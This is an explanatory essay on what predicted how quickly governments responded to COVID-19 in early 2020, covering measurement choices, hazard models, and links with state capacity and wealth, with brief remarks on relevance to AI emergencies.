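# What predicted fast government reaction to COVID-19, and what carries over to AI emergencies

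## Governments and the new coronavirus, January to April 2020

COVID-19 is an infectious respiratory disease that emerged in Wuhan, China, at the end of 2019. The virus that causes it, SARS-CoV-2, spreads from person to person, often before the carrier feels ill, and in the first months there was no vaccine or proven drug against it. Governments could only try to find infected people or limit contact among everyone else by closing schools, banning gatherings, turning travellers away and ordering whole populations to stay at home. Almost every government took some of these measures between January and April 2020, but they acted days or weeks apart, and the differences in timing do not follow simply from how far the virus had spread in each country.

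Researchers have since tried to explain those gaps by wealth, competent administration, memories of earlier epidemics, public trust, elections and the example of neighbours. Their answers also matter for AI emergencies, in which an AI system would cause harm or act outside its permitted limits, and the harm would grow within hours to weeks. Governments would then face a similar choice between deciding early on little evidence and waiting until the problem is several times larger. Early 2020 left an unusually full record of governments making that choice at the same time.

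### From Wuhan to a pandemic

On 31 December 2019, Chinese authorities notified the World Health Organization (WHO) of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases (*Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*). Ru, Yang and Zou (2020) describe the following weeks in *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*. Thailand reported the first case outside China on 13 January. A week later, the epidemiologist Zhong Nanshan confirmed on Chinese national television that the virus spreads between people. At 2:30 a.m. on 23 January, when there were 444 confirmed cases, the Chinese government sealed off Wuhan and several nearby cities. The quarantine covered about 57 million people, a scale no country had tried before.

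The WHO declared a "public health emergency of international concern" on 30 January, the highest alarm its rules then provided. Fewer than 150 people outside mainland China had tested positive by then, so other governments had few or no cases of their own to react to. Some still reacted to the news from China. Israel barred travellers from China on 1 February, becoming the fourth rich country to restrict entry, after Turkey, Italy and the United States (Ginzburg, Barasche-Berdah and colleagues, 2023, *Timing, extent and outcomes of public health measures in the first wave*). Measures affecting countries' own residents came later. Of the 50 countries compared in that paper, only 15 had begun cancelling mass events before 11 March, and only Hong Kong, South Korea and Switzerland had done so more than a week before that date.

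Italy locked down a number of northern towns on 22 and 23 February and closed the region's universities, then closed schools nationwide on 5 March. On 9 March it locked down the whole country, which by then had 7,375 confirmed cases and 366 deaths (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges in control of COVID-19*). The WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, which added no legal force to its January declaration.

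Lockdowns followed quickly. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) lists lockdowns in Ireland on 12 March, Albania and Poland on 13 March, Spain on 14 March, Serbia on 15 March, and Austria, the Czech Republic and Lithuania on 16 March. The British government advised people on 16 March to avoid contact and ordered them on 23 March to stay at home. India locked down on 24 March with 434 confirmed cases and South Africa on 27 March with 927. Both locked down more than two weeks after Italy but with far fewer confirmed cases, so whether they were faster than Italy depends on whether speed is measured by date or by case count.

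By early April almost all countries had closed their schools. Of the 50 countries Ginzburg and colleagues studied, 47 closed their primary schools during the first wave, all except Australia, Iceland and Sweden. Only 25 ordered a nationwide lockdown.

### What governments could do, and the record of what they did

Governments can take two kinds of measures. Containment measures, such as closing schools and workplaces or ordering people to stay at home, reduce contact among everyone, infected or not. They need little preparation but disrupt the whole society from the first day. Health measures target the infected by testing people with symptoms, isolating those who test positive and tracing their contacts. They disrupt the rest of the population very little, but they require laboratories, trained staff and a system that works within days.

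Whether the second family suffices depends on how much transmission happens before symptoms appear. Epidemiologists describe a virus by its basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. To stop the spread, a government has to prevent a share of transmission equal to 1 − 1/R0. In one example from Pellis and colleagues, R0 is 4 and the share is 75%, but isolating the sick can achieve it because people infect others only after symptoms appear. In their other example, R0 is 2 and the share is only 50%, but isolating the sick misses most transmission because it happens before symptoms. A government must then either trace contacts very quickly or quarantine large numbers of healthy people.

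SARS-CoV-2 spread partly before symptoms. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) estimates that its R0 in England was about 2.8, which means that about 64% of transmission had to be prevented to stop cases growing. Arnold and colleagues note that few countries had enough testing and tracing capacity at the outset to do this without closures. Tracing is cheaper than closures but gets harder as cases multiply, so governments that did not act in February lost that option first.

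Nearly every study of government speed takes its dates from one source. The Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, which a team at Oxford University's school of government started in February 2020, follows more than 180 countries day by day from 1 January 2020. Hale, Angrist and colleagues, in *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*, explain the method. More than 400 volunteers read announcements and press reports in 88 languages and scored 19 kinds of policy, and a second person reviewed every entry. *Restricting Human Movement During the COVID-19 Pandemic* has a plain list of the eight that count as containment and closure:

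- school closures
- workplace closures
- cancellation of public events
- limits on the size of gatherings
- closure of public transport
- stay-at-home requirements
- restrictions on internal movement
- restrictions on international travel

Most of the scores use ordinal scales. For schools, 0 means no measure, 1 a recommendation to close, 2 an order covering some types of school and 3 an order covering all. The team combines the scores into indices from 0 to 100. The best known, the Stringency Index, covers the eight closure policies and public information campaigns.

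According to figures in *The COVID-19 pandemic and the timing of government response*, Sweden scored 22 on the tracker's overall response index on 16 March 2020, while Finland scored 57, Norway 60 and Denmark 66. A month later Sweden scored 65, slightly above Finland. These scores suggest that, at least in the first wave, Sweden was late to act more than it was unwilling to act.

The tracker's limits affect every study that uses it. France and the United Kingdom received the same score for their stay-at-home orders in spring 2020, although French residents had to fill in a form to leave the house and British residents did not. When a measure covers only one region, the coders record the strictest rule in force and flag it as "targeted", so a large country with one locked-down province can look stricter than it was. Most governments also acted within the same two weeks of March, which limits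 the variation between countries available for statistical analysis.

### What eight days cost

An unchecked epidemic grows by a constant factor each day. If cases double every *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies them by 2^(*t*/*d*). Pellis and colleagues estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before governments intervened.

If two countries each have 100 confirmed cases on the same day, cases double every three days, and one country acts at once while the other waits eight days, the second will have about 635 cases when it acts (100 × 2^(8/3)).

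Neither government sees a result straight away, because people already infected go on falling ill, entering hospital and testing positive. Pellis and colleagues found that the curve typically did not bend until at least nine days after a measure began. In nine days the count doubles three more times, so it reaches about 800 in the first country and about 5,000 in the second before anything seems to work. The lag also tempts governments to conclude that the first measure has failed and to add another before they can judge it.

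The effect of a delay depends on the doubling time. Across the European countries that Pellis and colleagues examined, the doubling time ranged from 2.2 to 4.3 days, so an epidemic would grow between a little under fourfold and twelvefold during an eight-day delay. Planners in February 2020 had less accurate estimates, mostly five to seven days and based largely on the outbreak in Wuhan. At seven days, the epidemic would grow only 2.2-fold over the same delay. A minister who hesitated because of those estimates made a defensible decision, but the figure behind it was wrong.

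### Whether acting earlier saved lives

Most of the detailed evidence concerns England, which locked down two weeks after Italy. Arnold and colleagues found that confirmed cases there multiplied by 1.21 a day at first, by 1.06 a day once voluntary distancing had taken effect, and by 0.96 a day under lockdown, which means they shrank. The researchers then simulated the epidemic with both distancing and lockdown a week earlier. In the simulation, there were 74% fewer confirmed cases by 1 June and about 34,000 fewer deaths, and the lockdown could have ended after 35 days instead of 69.

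This estimate is another form of the doubling calculation. Multiplying 1.21 by itself seven times gives 3.8, and dividing cases by 3.8 removes 74% of them. The estimate assumes that people would have complied just as well a week sooner, with fewer deaths in the news to frighten them.

Knock and colleagues built a much fuller model, with separate compartments for care homes and hospitals, and fitted it to deaths, admissions, test results and antibody surveys. A lockdown one week earlier would have cut first-wave deaths in England from 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400. A lockdown one week later would have raised them to 132,800. Delaying by a week would therefore have added more than three times as many deaths as acting a week earlier would have prevented, as exponential growth implies. The date of lifting mattered far less. Ending the lockdown two weeks sooner would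 have added about 9,400 deaths by December, with a range that includes zero.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on these decisions on 20 November 2025. Its report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), dates the first meeting of the government's emergency scientific committee to 22 January 2020, the day before Wuhan locked down. The order to stay at home came two months later. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement on publication, Hallett called February "a lost month" and the response as a whole "too little, too late". She said that locking down one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England up to 1 July, a reduction of 48%. The model of Knock and colleagues gives the same reduction in deaths to the nearest thousand, so Hallett's figure should not count as independent confirmation.

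Hallett also claimed, with weaker support, that if the advisory restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the mandatory lockdown might have been shorter, and "conceivably" unnecessary. The growth rates of Arnold and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because cases still rose by about 6% a day under voluntary distancing, doubling every twelve days. Earlier advice would have given the government more time, but it would still have needed tracing, further limits, a lockdown or some other measure to bring cases down.

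Studies of other places also link earlier action to better outcomes, but less clearly. Ginzburg and colleagues found that, for all ten measures they examined, countries that acted sooner after their hundredth case had fewer deaths per head 60 days later. They also found that countries that reached 100 cases early had more deaths regardless of what they did next, so part of the apparent benefit of acting quickly may come from the virus happening to arrive later. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, which modelled the island of Ireland, found that starting a lockdown one or two weeks earlier reduced hospital admissions in most scenarios. But shifting the second lockdown by one week made no clear difference. Contact between people was already falling before that lockdown began, so an earlier start had less growth to prevent.

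*How much does government's short-term response matter for explaining cross-country variation* (2024), an analysis of 84 countries, attributes about 9% of the variation in infections to the strictness and speed of the early government response. A measure of cultural individualism accounted for about as much. Both shares depend heavily on which other variables are in the model, and confirmed cases are a poor measure of infections where testing was scarce. Still, the result suggests that the speed of a government's response does not by itself explain how well a country fared.

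### The case against haste

Nobody seriously disputes that closures themselves did harm. Hallett, who thinks the lockdowns "undoubtedly saved lives", also says that they halted ordinary childhood, delayed the diagnosis of other illnesses, widened inequalities and harmed people's mental health. Critics go further and argue that the benefits did not justify the harm. Arbel and colleagues, in an estimate cited by Ginzburg and colleagues, put the cost of Israel's first lockdown at 36.4 to 38.6 billion shekels, or more than 36 million shekels for each death prevented. The country's first vaccination campaign cost about 21,000 shekels for each death prevented.

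Those numbers imply that the lockdown prevented roughly a thousand deaths, and the cost per life saved depends heavily on that estimate. If another week or two of unchecked spread would have had the same effect in Israel as Knock and colleagues think one week would have had in England, the cost per life saved would be much lower. The comparison with vaccines is also unfair in one respect, since no government could buy them in March 2020.

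A better argument against haste is that a government may hurry into the wrong measure. Ginzburg and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths, 60 days after the hundredth case, between the half of their countries that locked down and the half that did not. That comparison is crude, because the countries with the worst outbreaks had the most reason to lock down, but it is consistent with several Nordic and Asian countries getting through the first wave with lighter rules. School closures are even more contested. Ginzburg and colleagues also cite a British modelling study by Rice and colleagues, which found that closing schools relieved intensive care in the short term but raised total deaths by prolonging the epidemic.

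Knock and colleagues qualify their main result by noting that an earlier lockdown leaves more people without immunity and can produce a larger second wave unless the autumn measures also come earlier. Acting quickly in March gave governments time, and the value of that time depended on how they used it. Studies of response speed do not measure how well governments used that time. They rank a government that closed every school at its tenth case ahead of one that spent the same two weeks building up its testing, even if the second government chose better.

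The UK's response had both failings. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), rejected the charge that ministers were wrong to lock down on 23 March and found that they should have done so a week earlier. It also found a failure to examine how a lockdown would affect schoolchildren, workers and the vulnerable. When the lockdown began, none of the four UK governments had a strategy for ending it.

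## What counts as a fast response and how it is measured

Response speed is the time, or the number of confirmed cases, between a chosen starting point and the day a government adopts a given measure. Researchers have to choose how to define each part. The starting point could be a fixed date, the country's first or tenth confirmed case, or the day the WHO declared a pandemic. The measure could be a school closure, a lockdown or testing for anyone with symptoms. It could count as adopted when a minister announces it or when it takes effect, and when it covers one province or the whole country. All of these choices are defensible, but they rank the same countries differently, and a factor that seems to speed governments up under one choice can seem to slow them down under another.

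### Four governments and their schools

Researchers often measure how fast a government responded by when it closed schools. Nearly every government had done so by early April 2020, so they differed mainly in timing. Most governments can also close schools without new legislation, as they routinely do in bad weather. *Precaution and Proportionality in Pandemic Politics* (Cronert 2022) lists the dates of first cases and school closures for 173 countries, and four of them show how much a country's measured speed depends on the way it is counted.

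El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, announced a three-week school closure on 11 March, eight days before the country confirmed its first case. Egypt confirmed its first case on 14 February. On 9 March its education minister was still rejecting public calls to close schools, partly because of the likely effect on tourism and the stock exchange. Egypt's schools closed on 15 March, 30 days after the first case. By Cronert's dates for the first school closure, the same interval was 47 days in the United Kingdom and 75 in Singapore.

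The British and Singaporean figures cover different intervals. Britain's 47 days run to the announcement on 18 March, when the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told the House of Commons that schools would stay closed after that Friday afternoon (UK Parliament, *Statement from Education Secretary on Education Settings update*, 2020). The first Monday without school was 23 March, day 52. Singapore's 75 days run to the closing itself on 7 April, which the government had announced on 3 April, day 71. Singapore is slower by either measure, but the gap shrinks from 28 days to 24 if both countries are counted to the announcement, or to 23 if both are counted to the closing.

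Singapore's closing date is debatable. *Preschools and Student care centres to suspend general services* (Singapore's Ministry of Social and Family Development, 2020) dates the switch to full home learning to 8 April, a day later than Cronert does. Pupils had already begun staying home one day a week, under a plan announced on 27 March in *Schools to Implement One Day of Home-Based Learning a Week* (Singapore's Ministry of Education, 2020). A researcher who counts partial closures would date Singapore's closure to the start of April.

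The table puts all four countries on one basis, the day the schools actually closed.

| Country | First confirmed case | Schools closed | Days from first case | Days from 28 January | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador | 19 March | 12 March | −7 | 44 | 0 |
| Egypt | 14 February | 15 March | 30 | 47 | 110 |
| United Kingdom | 31 January | 23 March | 52 | 55 | 5,468 (on 18 March) |
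| Singapore | 23 January | 7 April | 75 | 70 | 1,481 |

El Salvador comes first and Egypt second in every column. Measured in days, the United Kingdom was 15 to 23 days faster than Singapore, but Singapore closed its schools with about a quarter as many confirmed cases. The choice of measure matters far more for other pairs, such as Nepal and the Netherlands. Nepal closed its schools 54 days after its first case and the Netherlands 18 days after its own, so the Dutch government looks three times as fast. Counted from 28 January, they took almost the same time, 51 and 48 days. But Nepal had one confirmed case when it closed its schools, and the Netherlands had 1,416.

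The result also depends on which measure the researcher chooses. Singapore began to look for and isolate suspected cases among travellers from Wuhan on 2 January, three weeks before its first confirmed case and more than two months before El Salvador took any action on schools. Singapore's education minister explained in March that schools could stay open because the government still had other options. Britain was likewise among the first in Europe to adopt testing and tracing and among the last to close schools. Cronert therefore treats the time to closure as a sign of strategy, in which governments that close early ask everyone to make sacrifices as a precaution and those that close late bet that narrower measures will be enough. On this reading, a late closure can come from a quick and capable government or from a slow one, and the date alone does not show which.

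Speed is also harder to measure in large countries, where some areas may close schools before others. Cronert's main analysis counts the first school closure anywhere in a country, whether ordered or only advised. By that rule, Germany closed its schools on 26 February, with 27 confirmed cases. If only nationwide closures count, Germany does not appear to have closed its schools at all, because its states made the decision. France took 39 days if any closure counts and 52 if only nationwide closures do.

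### Where the clock starts

Delay can be measured from the first confirmed case, when the virus is officially in the country, but this works poorly for governments that acted earlier. Of Cronert's 173 governments, 22 closed schools before they had confirmed any case. The Solomon Islands did so 206 days before its first case, and it makes little sense to call its government 206 days faster than one that closed schools on the day of its first case. *Timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions to mitigate COVID-19 transmission* (Summan and Nandi, 2021), which covers school closures, lockdowns and travel bans, records a delay of zero whenever a government acted before its first confirmed case.

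Summan and Nandi also counted from the fifth and the tenth case, and the order of the world's regions changed. These are their average delays in days:

| Region | From the 1st case | From the 5th case | From the 10th case |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 37.6 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 19.4 | 12.3 | 10.3 |

South Asian governments took almost twice as long to respond as European and Central Asian ones counting from the first case, but less time counting from the fifth. Cronert's list dates the first confirmed cases in Nepal, Sri Lanka and India to between 25 and 30 January, and all three countries then found very few more for weeks. Sri Lanka had six when it closed its schools on 13 March. Counting from the first case therefore seems to have made these governments look slower by including weeks with little sign of spread. Each South Asian average is based on only ten to twelve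 observations, so a single country can change it a good deal.

The choice of starting point changes the size of other differences but doesn't reverse them. In Summan and Nandi's sample, governments in the better-prepared half, ranked by an index of health security, acted on average 12.4 days later than the other half when the researchers counted from the first case, and 9.4 days later when they counted from the tenth.

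Counting days from a fixed calendar date works even for governments that act before their first case. It also gives the same ranking whichever date the researcher picks, because moving the date adds or subtracts the same number of days for every country. But it ignores when the virus arrived, so a government that closed schools on 16 March with two thousand cases gets the same score as one that closed them that day with two cases.

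An early draft by Cronert, *Democracy, State Capacity, and COVID-19 Related School Closures* (2020), measured the time to school closure from each country's tenth confirmed case and covered 134 countries. The published version counts from 28 January, the day after the first closures in China, Hong Kong and Mongolia, and covers up to 170 countries. Both versions found that democracies closed their schools sooner, which makes the finding slightly more credible.

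### The daily chance of acting

Average delay is also a poor measure when some governments act very late or never act. Summan and Nandi's regressions of delay include only measures taken within 30 or 45 days of the first case. This excludes school closures in both the United Kingdom and Singapore, so the slowest responses are missing.

The usual remedy is the Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients survive. It estimates the hazard, meaning the chance that a government which has not yet acted acts on a given day. A government that never acts stays in the data as one that kept not acting. In Cronert's main analysis the average hazard is about 2%, since the 170 countries supply 8,081 days on which a government could still close its schools, and all but one of them (Nicaragua) did so by 7 April. The model has the form

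h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard on day t, shared by all countries in a comparison. It can change freely from day to day, and it jumped in mid-March. The x's are the factors under study, such as a democracy score. A factor's hazard ratio is exp(b), the number the hazard is multiplied by when that factor rises by one unit and the others stay the same.

Government effectiveness is the World Bank's score for the quality of public services and the civil service. Cronert's main hazard ratio for it is 0.68 per point on a scale from 0 to 10. If 10% of comparable governments with schools still open close them on a given day, the share is 6.8% among governments one point higher and about 4.7% among those two points higher. At a steady 10% a day, about 35% of governments would still have their schools open after ten days, against 49% at 6.8%. Half would have closed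 them after about seven days at 10% and about ten days at 6.8%.

The standard error in Cronert's results implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.81, so the 6.8% could plausibly be anywhere from 5.8% to 8.1%.

The method estimates these ratios without estimating the baseline. Each time a government closes its schools, the calculation compares it with all those whose schools are still open. Suppose three governments still have their schools open and differ only in that one scores a point higher on government effectiveness. Their relative hazards are 1, 1 and 0.68. The higher-scoring government has a chance of 0.68/2.68, or 25%, of being the next to close its schools, instead of a third. The software calculates this probability for every closure and picks the values of b that make the actual order of closures most probable.

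Some hazard ratios reflect only how the dates were coded. Cronert usually dates a closure to the first working day after its announcement. This produces a hazard ratio of 0.07 for weekends, which doesn't show that governments rarely act on a Saturday or Sunday. It also gives 43 of the 173 governments the same closing date, Monday 16 March, whether they decided on the Thursday before or on the Sunday night.

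Cronert compares countries only with others that confirmed their first case on the same day. This accounts for governments hit later acting at an earlier stage of their outbreaks, partly because they had seen what happened elsewhere. It also makes some comparison groups very small. The United Kingdom is compared only with Italy and Russia, and Singapore only with Vietnam, because Hong Kong had already closed its schools before the measurement period began. Egypt was the only country with a first case on 14 February, so it has no comparison and adds nothing to the estimate. The largest group, twelve countries with a first case on 14 March, includes Ghana, Guatemala, Rwanda and Venezuela. The four governments in the table above illustrate Cronert's argument, but the analysis does not compare them with one another.

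### Counting cases instead of days

Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit (2021), in *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences*, prefer to measure speed by the number of confirmed cases when a government made its decision, because news coverage and political debate drew on that number. They studied at most 31 countries: the EU members plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and Iceland. For each country, they recorded the dates, up to 1 April 2020, when the government announced a nationwide school closure and a national lockdown.

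The study used the natural logarithm of the case count, which suits a quantity that grows by doubling. A coefficient of 0.7 means that a country one step higher on some factor had about twice as many cases when its government acted, since e^0.7 is about 2. For most factors, one step is a standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. Pellis and colleagues estimated that cases in Europe doubled about every three days, so twice as many cases means a delay of about three days. For government effectiveness, one step went with almost 200% more cases at the time of the school closure, which is nearly three times as many, or a delay of a little under five days. The gaps between European countries look modest when measured in days, though a five-day delay mattered a lot in March 2020.

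Toshkov and colleagues entered most factors one at a time, controlling only for population size, because 31 countries are too few for a regression with many variables. They also used a Cox model to analyze the days from the first case to the decision, and the associations had the same directions. A few models of school closures combine two or three factors and add the date of the first case.

For governments that had not acted by 1 April, the main analysis uses the case count on that date. That count is a minimum, so the method makes the slowest governments look somewhat faster than they were.

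### Quick or slow by a deadline

*Exploring the relationship between national governance indicators and speed of initial government response* (Nagasivam, Fryatt and colleagues, 2022) classified 116 low- and middle-income countries as quicker or slower. A government was "quicker" if it reached 25 out of 100 on the Oxford tracker's index of containment and health measures within seven days of the country's first case or the WHO's pandemic declaration of 11 March, whichever came earlier. A government could score 25 by closing its borders completely, cancelling all public events and running a coordinated information campaign. By this test, 57 countries were quicker and 59 slower.

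The researchers chose a score of 25 as the threshold because it divided the sample roughly in half, which helps the statistics, but the score has no special meaning for public health. Within seven days, 93% of countries reached a score of 5, 49% reached 25, and 9% reached 50. The researchers reran the analysis with thresholds of 20, 25 and 30 and time limits of six, seven and eight days. Government effectiveness had a significant link with a faster response in all nine versions. A link between being an island and responding slowly held up in only three, and it may be spurious, because an island that shut its borders may have needed little else and so never reached 25.

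Because the outcome is yes or no, Nagasivam and colleagues report odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 75% chance means odds of 3. Their odds ratio for government effectiveness is 13.9 per point, which means that a country one point higher has 13.9 times the odds of a fast response, not 13.9 times the chance. A one-point increase corresponds to a rise in the chance from 50% to 93%, or from 10% to 61%.

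One point is also a large difference on this scale, on which the study's countries ranged from −2.5 to 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.66. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 52.5, so the country that started at 50% could end up anywhere between 79% and 98%.

This result points the opposite way from those of Cronert and of Toshkov and colleagues, who link government effectiveness with slower closures. The studies cover different countries and measures and use different starting points and definitions of speed, so their disagreement does not show that any of them is wrong.

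### The first case depends on who is looking

Differences in testing cause the most awkward problem in this literature, because a country that tests more finds its first case sooner and can therefore look slower to respond. Suppose the virus enters two countries on the same day and both governments close schools 40 days later. One tests widely and finds its first case on day 10. The other tests little and finds it on day 25. Counted from the first detected case, the first government took 30 days and the second took 15, although both acted equally fast.

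Measuring speed by the number of confirmed cases when a government acts makes countries that detect more of their infections look slower. Suppose two countries both act on day 40, when each has 2,000 infections, but one has detected 20% of them and the other 5%. The first acts at 400 confirmed cases and the second at 100. That difference is two doublings, or about six days, and it comes entirely from testing.

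The distortion would matter less if it were random, but testing well takes the same money, staff and organisation that make a government effective. Toshkov and colleagues argue that their method needs only a correlation between confirmed and undetected cases across countries. That condition seems too weak. The logarithm of confirmed cases is the logarithm of infections plus the logarithm of the share detected. If every country detected the same share, the second term would shift them all equally and do no harm, but if effective governments detected a larger share, it would make them look slower. Testing could explain all of the near-tripling in Europe only if the share detected almost tripled with each standard deviation of government effectiveness. That seems unlikely, but testing could explain part of it.

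Cronert tested whether reporting errors affected the result by assuming that countries in the bottom tenth for democracy or government effectiveness reported their cases a week late and missed half of them. The hazard ratio barely moved, from 0.68 to 0.69. But the check covers only 17% of the countries and assumes the same error for each. Grouping countries by the date of their first reported case does not remove the problem either, because a country that found its first infection promptly can share a group with one where the virus had been spreading undetected for weeks.

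The results of Nagasivam and colleagues fit the same suspicion. Countries that confirmed a case before 11 March had 0.22 times the odds of being quicker, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 18%. Under their rule, Nepal, which had a case on 25 January, would have had to reach a score of 25 by 1 February to count as quicker, two days after the WHO's first alarm. Nagasivam and colleagues suggest that these governments were cautious because they had little information to act on, which is also plausible.

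The same difficulty would arise with an AI incident. A government that monitors AI systems closely would learn of the incident sooner, so its response time would be counted from an earlier point, and it could look slower than a government that learned of it from abroad.

### Late arrivals, small samples and strict rules

Countries that the virus reached later had the chance to learn from the others. In the further models by Toshkov and colleagues, for each day later that a country had its first case, it had roughly 6 to 9% fewer cases when it closed its schools. A country whose first case came ten days after its neighbour's would have closed schools with about half as many cases. Some of that difference comes from learning and some from policy copying, which means adopting a measure because other governments have adopted it. Some may come from timing alone, since governments that all closed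 schools in the same week of March would show this pattern even without learning. Toshkov and colleagues say that 31 countries over a few weeks provide too little data to separate copying from independent decisions.

Small samples also produce false leads. The researchers tested more than two dozen factors, each against two measures. At the usual 5% significance threshold, one or two of two dozen unrelated factors would typically pass by chance on each measure. The overall pattern in their results is stronger than chance would produce, but any single factor that barely passes deserves little weight.

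Other researchers study stringency, or how strict the rules were, which is easy to confuse with speed. Plümper and Neumayer, in *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment Policies in Europe*, asked whether party politics, electoral systems and trust explain how strict European countries' measures were. If one government holds a score of 40 on a strictness index for 30 days, and another does nothing for 15 days and then holds 80 for the next 15, both average 40, but the first acted 15 days earlier. A finding about average strictness is therefore not evidence for or against a claim about speed.

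None of these studies can show that a factor caused a fast or slow response, because governments differ in many ways at once. Toshkov and colleagues call their results associational and offer them as hypotheses for others to test. In their sample of 31 countries, Eastern European governments tended to close schools early, but they also tended to have a separate health ministry, lower effectiveness scores, less trust among citizens and a more recent history of authoritarian rule. Any of these, or something else those countries share, could explain the early closures, and the sample is too small to tell which.

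## State capacity and preparedness

In Europe, Toshkov and colleagues found that better-run governments closed their schools later, and most studies covering the whole world had similar results. In poorer countries, Nagasivam and colleagues found that better-run governments reacted faster, at least by the definition of speed they chose. Both teams started from the idea that well-run governments would react first because they employ trained officials, collect better information and can carry out what they decide.

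### Capacity, wealth, hospitals and plans

State capacity is a government's ability to form policies and carry them out through competent staff, money and reach. Most of these studies measure it with the World Bank's government effectiveness score. The score also covers the independence of the civil service and whether a government keeps to the policies it announces, but it includes nothing specific to epidemics.

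*COVID-19 and the state* (Gisselquist and Vaccaro, 2021) separates state capacity from authority, the ability to keep order throughout a territory, and from legitimacy, the population's consent to being governed. A government may be able to enforce a curfew but not to run a testing programme. *Party capacity, state capacity, and pandemic governance* (Li and Wang, 2026) splits capacity itself into administration, control of territory and health care. In its comparison of 52 African countries, some states with few doctors kept reported deaths low through competent administration and others through firm control of their territory. This finding is about deaths, not speed, but it suggests that one overall score for state capacity can hide quite different abilities.

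State capacity tends to come with wealth, health-system resources and formal preparedness. Wealth, usually measured as GDP per head, pays for good officials, but a closure also costs a richer country more in lost output. Health-system resources are the beds, doctors and nurses a country has when the epidemic arrives. Formal preparedness is what a government sets up before an outbreak, such as written plans, exercises and emergency centres. Its best-known measure, the 2019 Global Health Security Index from the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University, scores countries from 0 to 100.

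### Better-run states closed later

In Europe, Toshkov and colleagues found that each additional standard deviation of government effectiveness was associated with nearly three times as many cases when schools closed. Part of this gap has other causes, since the virus reached many well-run countries early and those countries are also rich. After the researchers controlled for the date of the first case, GDP per head and hospital resources, the figure fell to about twice as many cases, or a delay of roughly three days. In one of the two versions of this analysis, the link narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level.

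Cronert also found, in a worldwide sample, that more effective governments were slower to close schools, with a 32% lower daily chance of closure for each point of effectiveness (hazard ratio 0.68). A rise in effectiveness from the 25th to the 75th percentile, roughly from Egypt's level to Italy's, went with a delay of about eight days. The delay was about as long when Cronert also controlled for GDP per head, hospital beds, urbanisation and the share of children in the population. Measures of the state's power to tax and coerce made no difference, so the delay seems to come from the state's administration, particularly officials' influence on policy.

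The same rise in effectiveness was associated with a delay of 13 to 14 days among more democratic countries, but only 4 to 6 days among less democratic ones. Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which are autocratic and well administered, closed their schools fairly quickly.

Gisselquist and Vaccaro measured delays from each country's fifth confirmed case and used a different capacity index. Countries with higher capacity tended to wait longer, with correlations of 0.58 for closing schools and 0.53 for cancelling public events. Capacity by itself accounts for about a third of the variation in delay for schools and somewhat less for events. Most countries with a capacity score below 0.40 out of 1 closed their schools before their fifth case, Papua New Guinea by more than three weeks. Singapore closed its schools more than two months after its fifth case. The correlations are not adjusted for wealth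 or for when the virus arrived.

Siedschlag and Yan (2020), in *Containing the COVID-19 Pandemic*, looked at health systems rather than the whole state. They gathered data on 124 countries and measured how long after its first case each government introduced any domestic restriction, including recommendations. Countries with weaker health systems started sooner. Their estimates imply that a country scoring one standard deviation higher on health systems (21 points on a 100-point scale) had only about half the chance of starting on a given day. But the method cannot handle governments that acted before their first case, so the quickest governments are missing from the models of when governments started, which cover only 87 to 90 countries.

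Siedschlag and Yan also studied how long governments took to reach their strictest measures, and found that the health system made no detectable difference. Countries with good hospitals were slow to start, but once they had started, they reached their strictest measures about as quickly as other countries.

### Open borders

Travel restrictions complicate the pattern. *How does globalization affect COVID-19 responses?* (Bickley, Chan and colleagues, 2021) examined when governments began to screen, quarantine or ban arrivals. It focused on globalisation, measured by an index of trade, tourism, treaties, embassies and similar ties. Government effectiveness by itself had no significant link with the timing, but its combination with globalisation did.

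More globalised countries tended to restrict travel sooner if their governments were ineffective, but not if they were effective. At about Chad's level of government effectiveness, a one-standard-deviation increase in globalisation was associated with 2.5 times the daily chance of restricting travel. At about Austria's level, it was associated with a 12% lower chance.

Bickley and colleagues then ran the same analysis on domestic measures such as school closures, as a check. The combination of state capacity and globalisation did not matter there, as it should have if capable, globalised governments had been hesitant about everything. The researchers suggest that these governments hesitated over borders in particular because of their trade agreements and treaty commitments, and the link was strongest for formal ties of that kind. They add that the comparison is imperfect because most domestic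 measures came later, when governments had had more time to learn from one another.

### Wealth or capacity

Rich countries are mostly well-run countries, which makes it hard to say which of the two goes with delay. De Simone and Mourao (2021), in *What determines governments' response time to COVID-19?*, tried to separate them by measuring the days between the first case and the first restriction on internal travel in 109 countries. Richer countries took longer. With government effectiveness in the same model, twice the GDP per head went with a delay of about four and a half days. (De Simone and Mourao describe the effect as about eight days for each 1% of GDP per head, but this misreads a coefficient on a logarithm.)

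Government effectiveness was not statistically significant in that model, but the estimate is imprecise and does not rule out an important effect. It is 0.19 days for each percentile of the world ranking, so a rise from the 25th to the 75th percentile would mean about nine days of additional delay, close to Cronert's eight. In Toshkov and colleagues' models, by contrast, effectiveness kept most of its link with delay, and GDP per head added almost nothing. When two factors are this closely correlated, the choice of countries and controls can decide which of them seems to matter.

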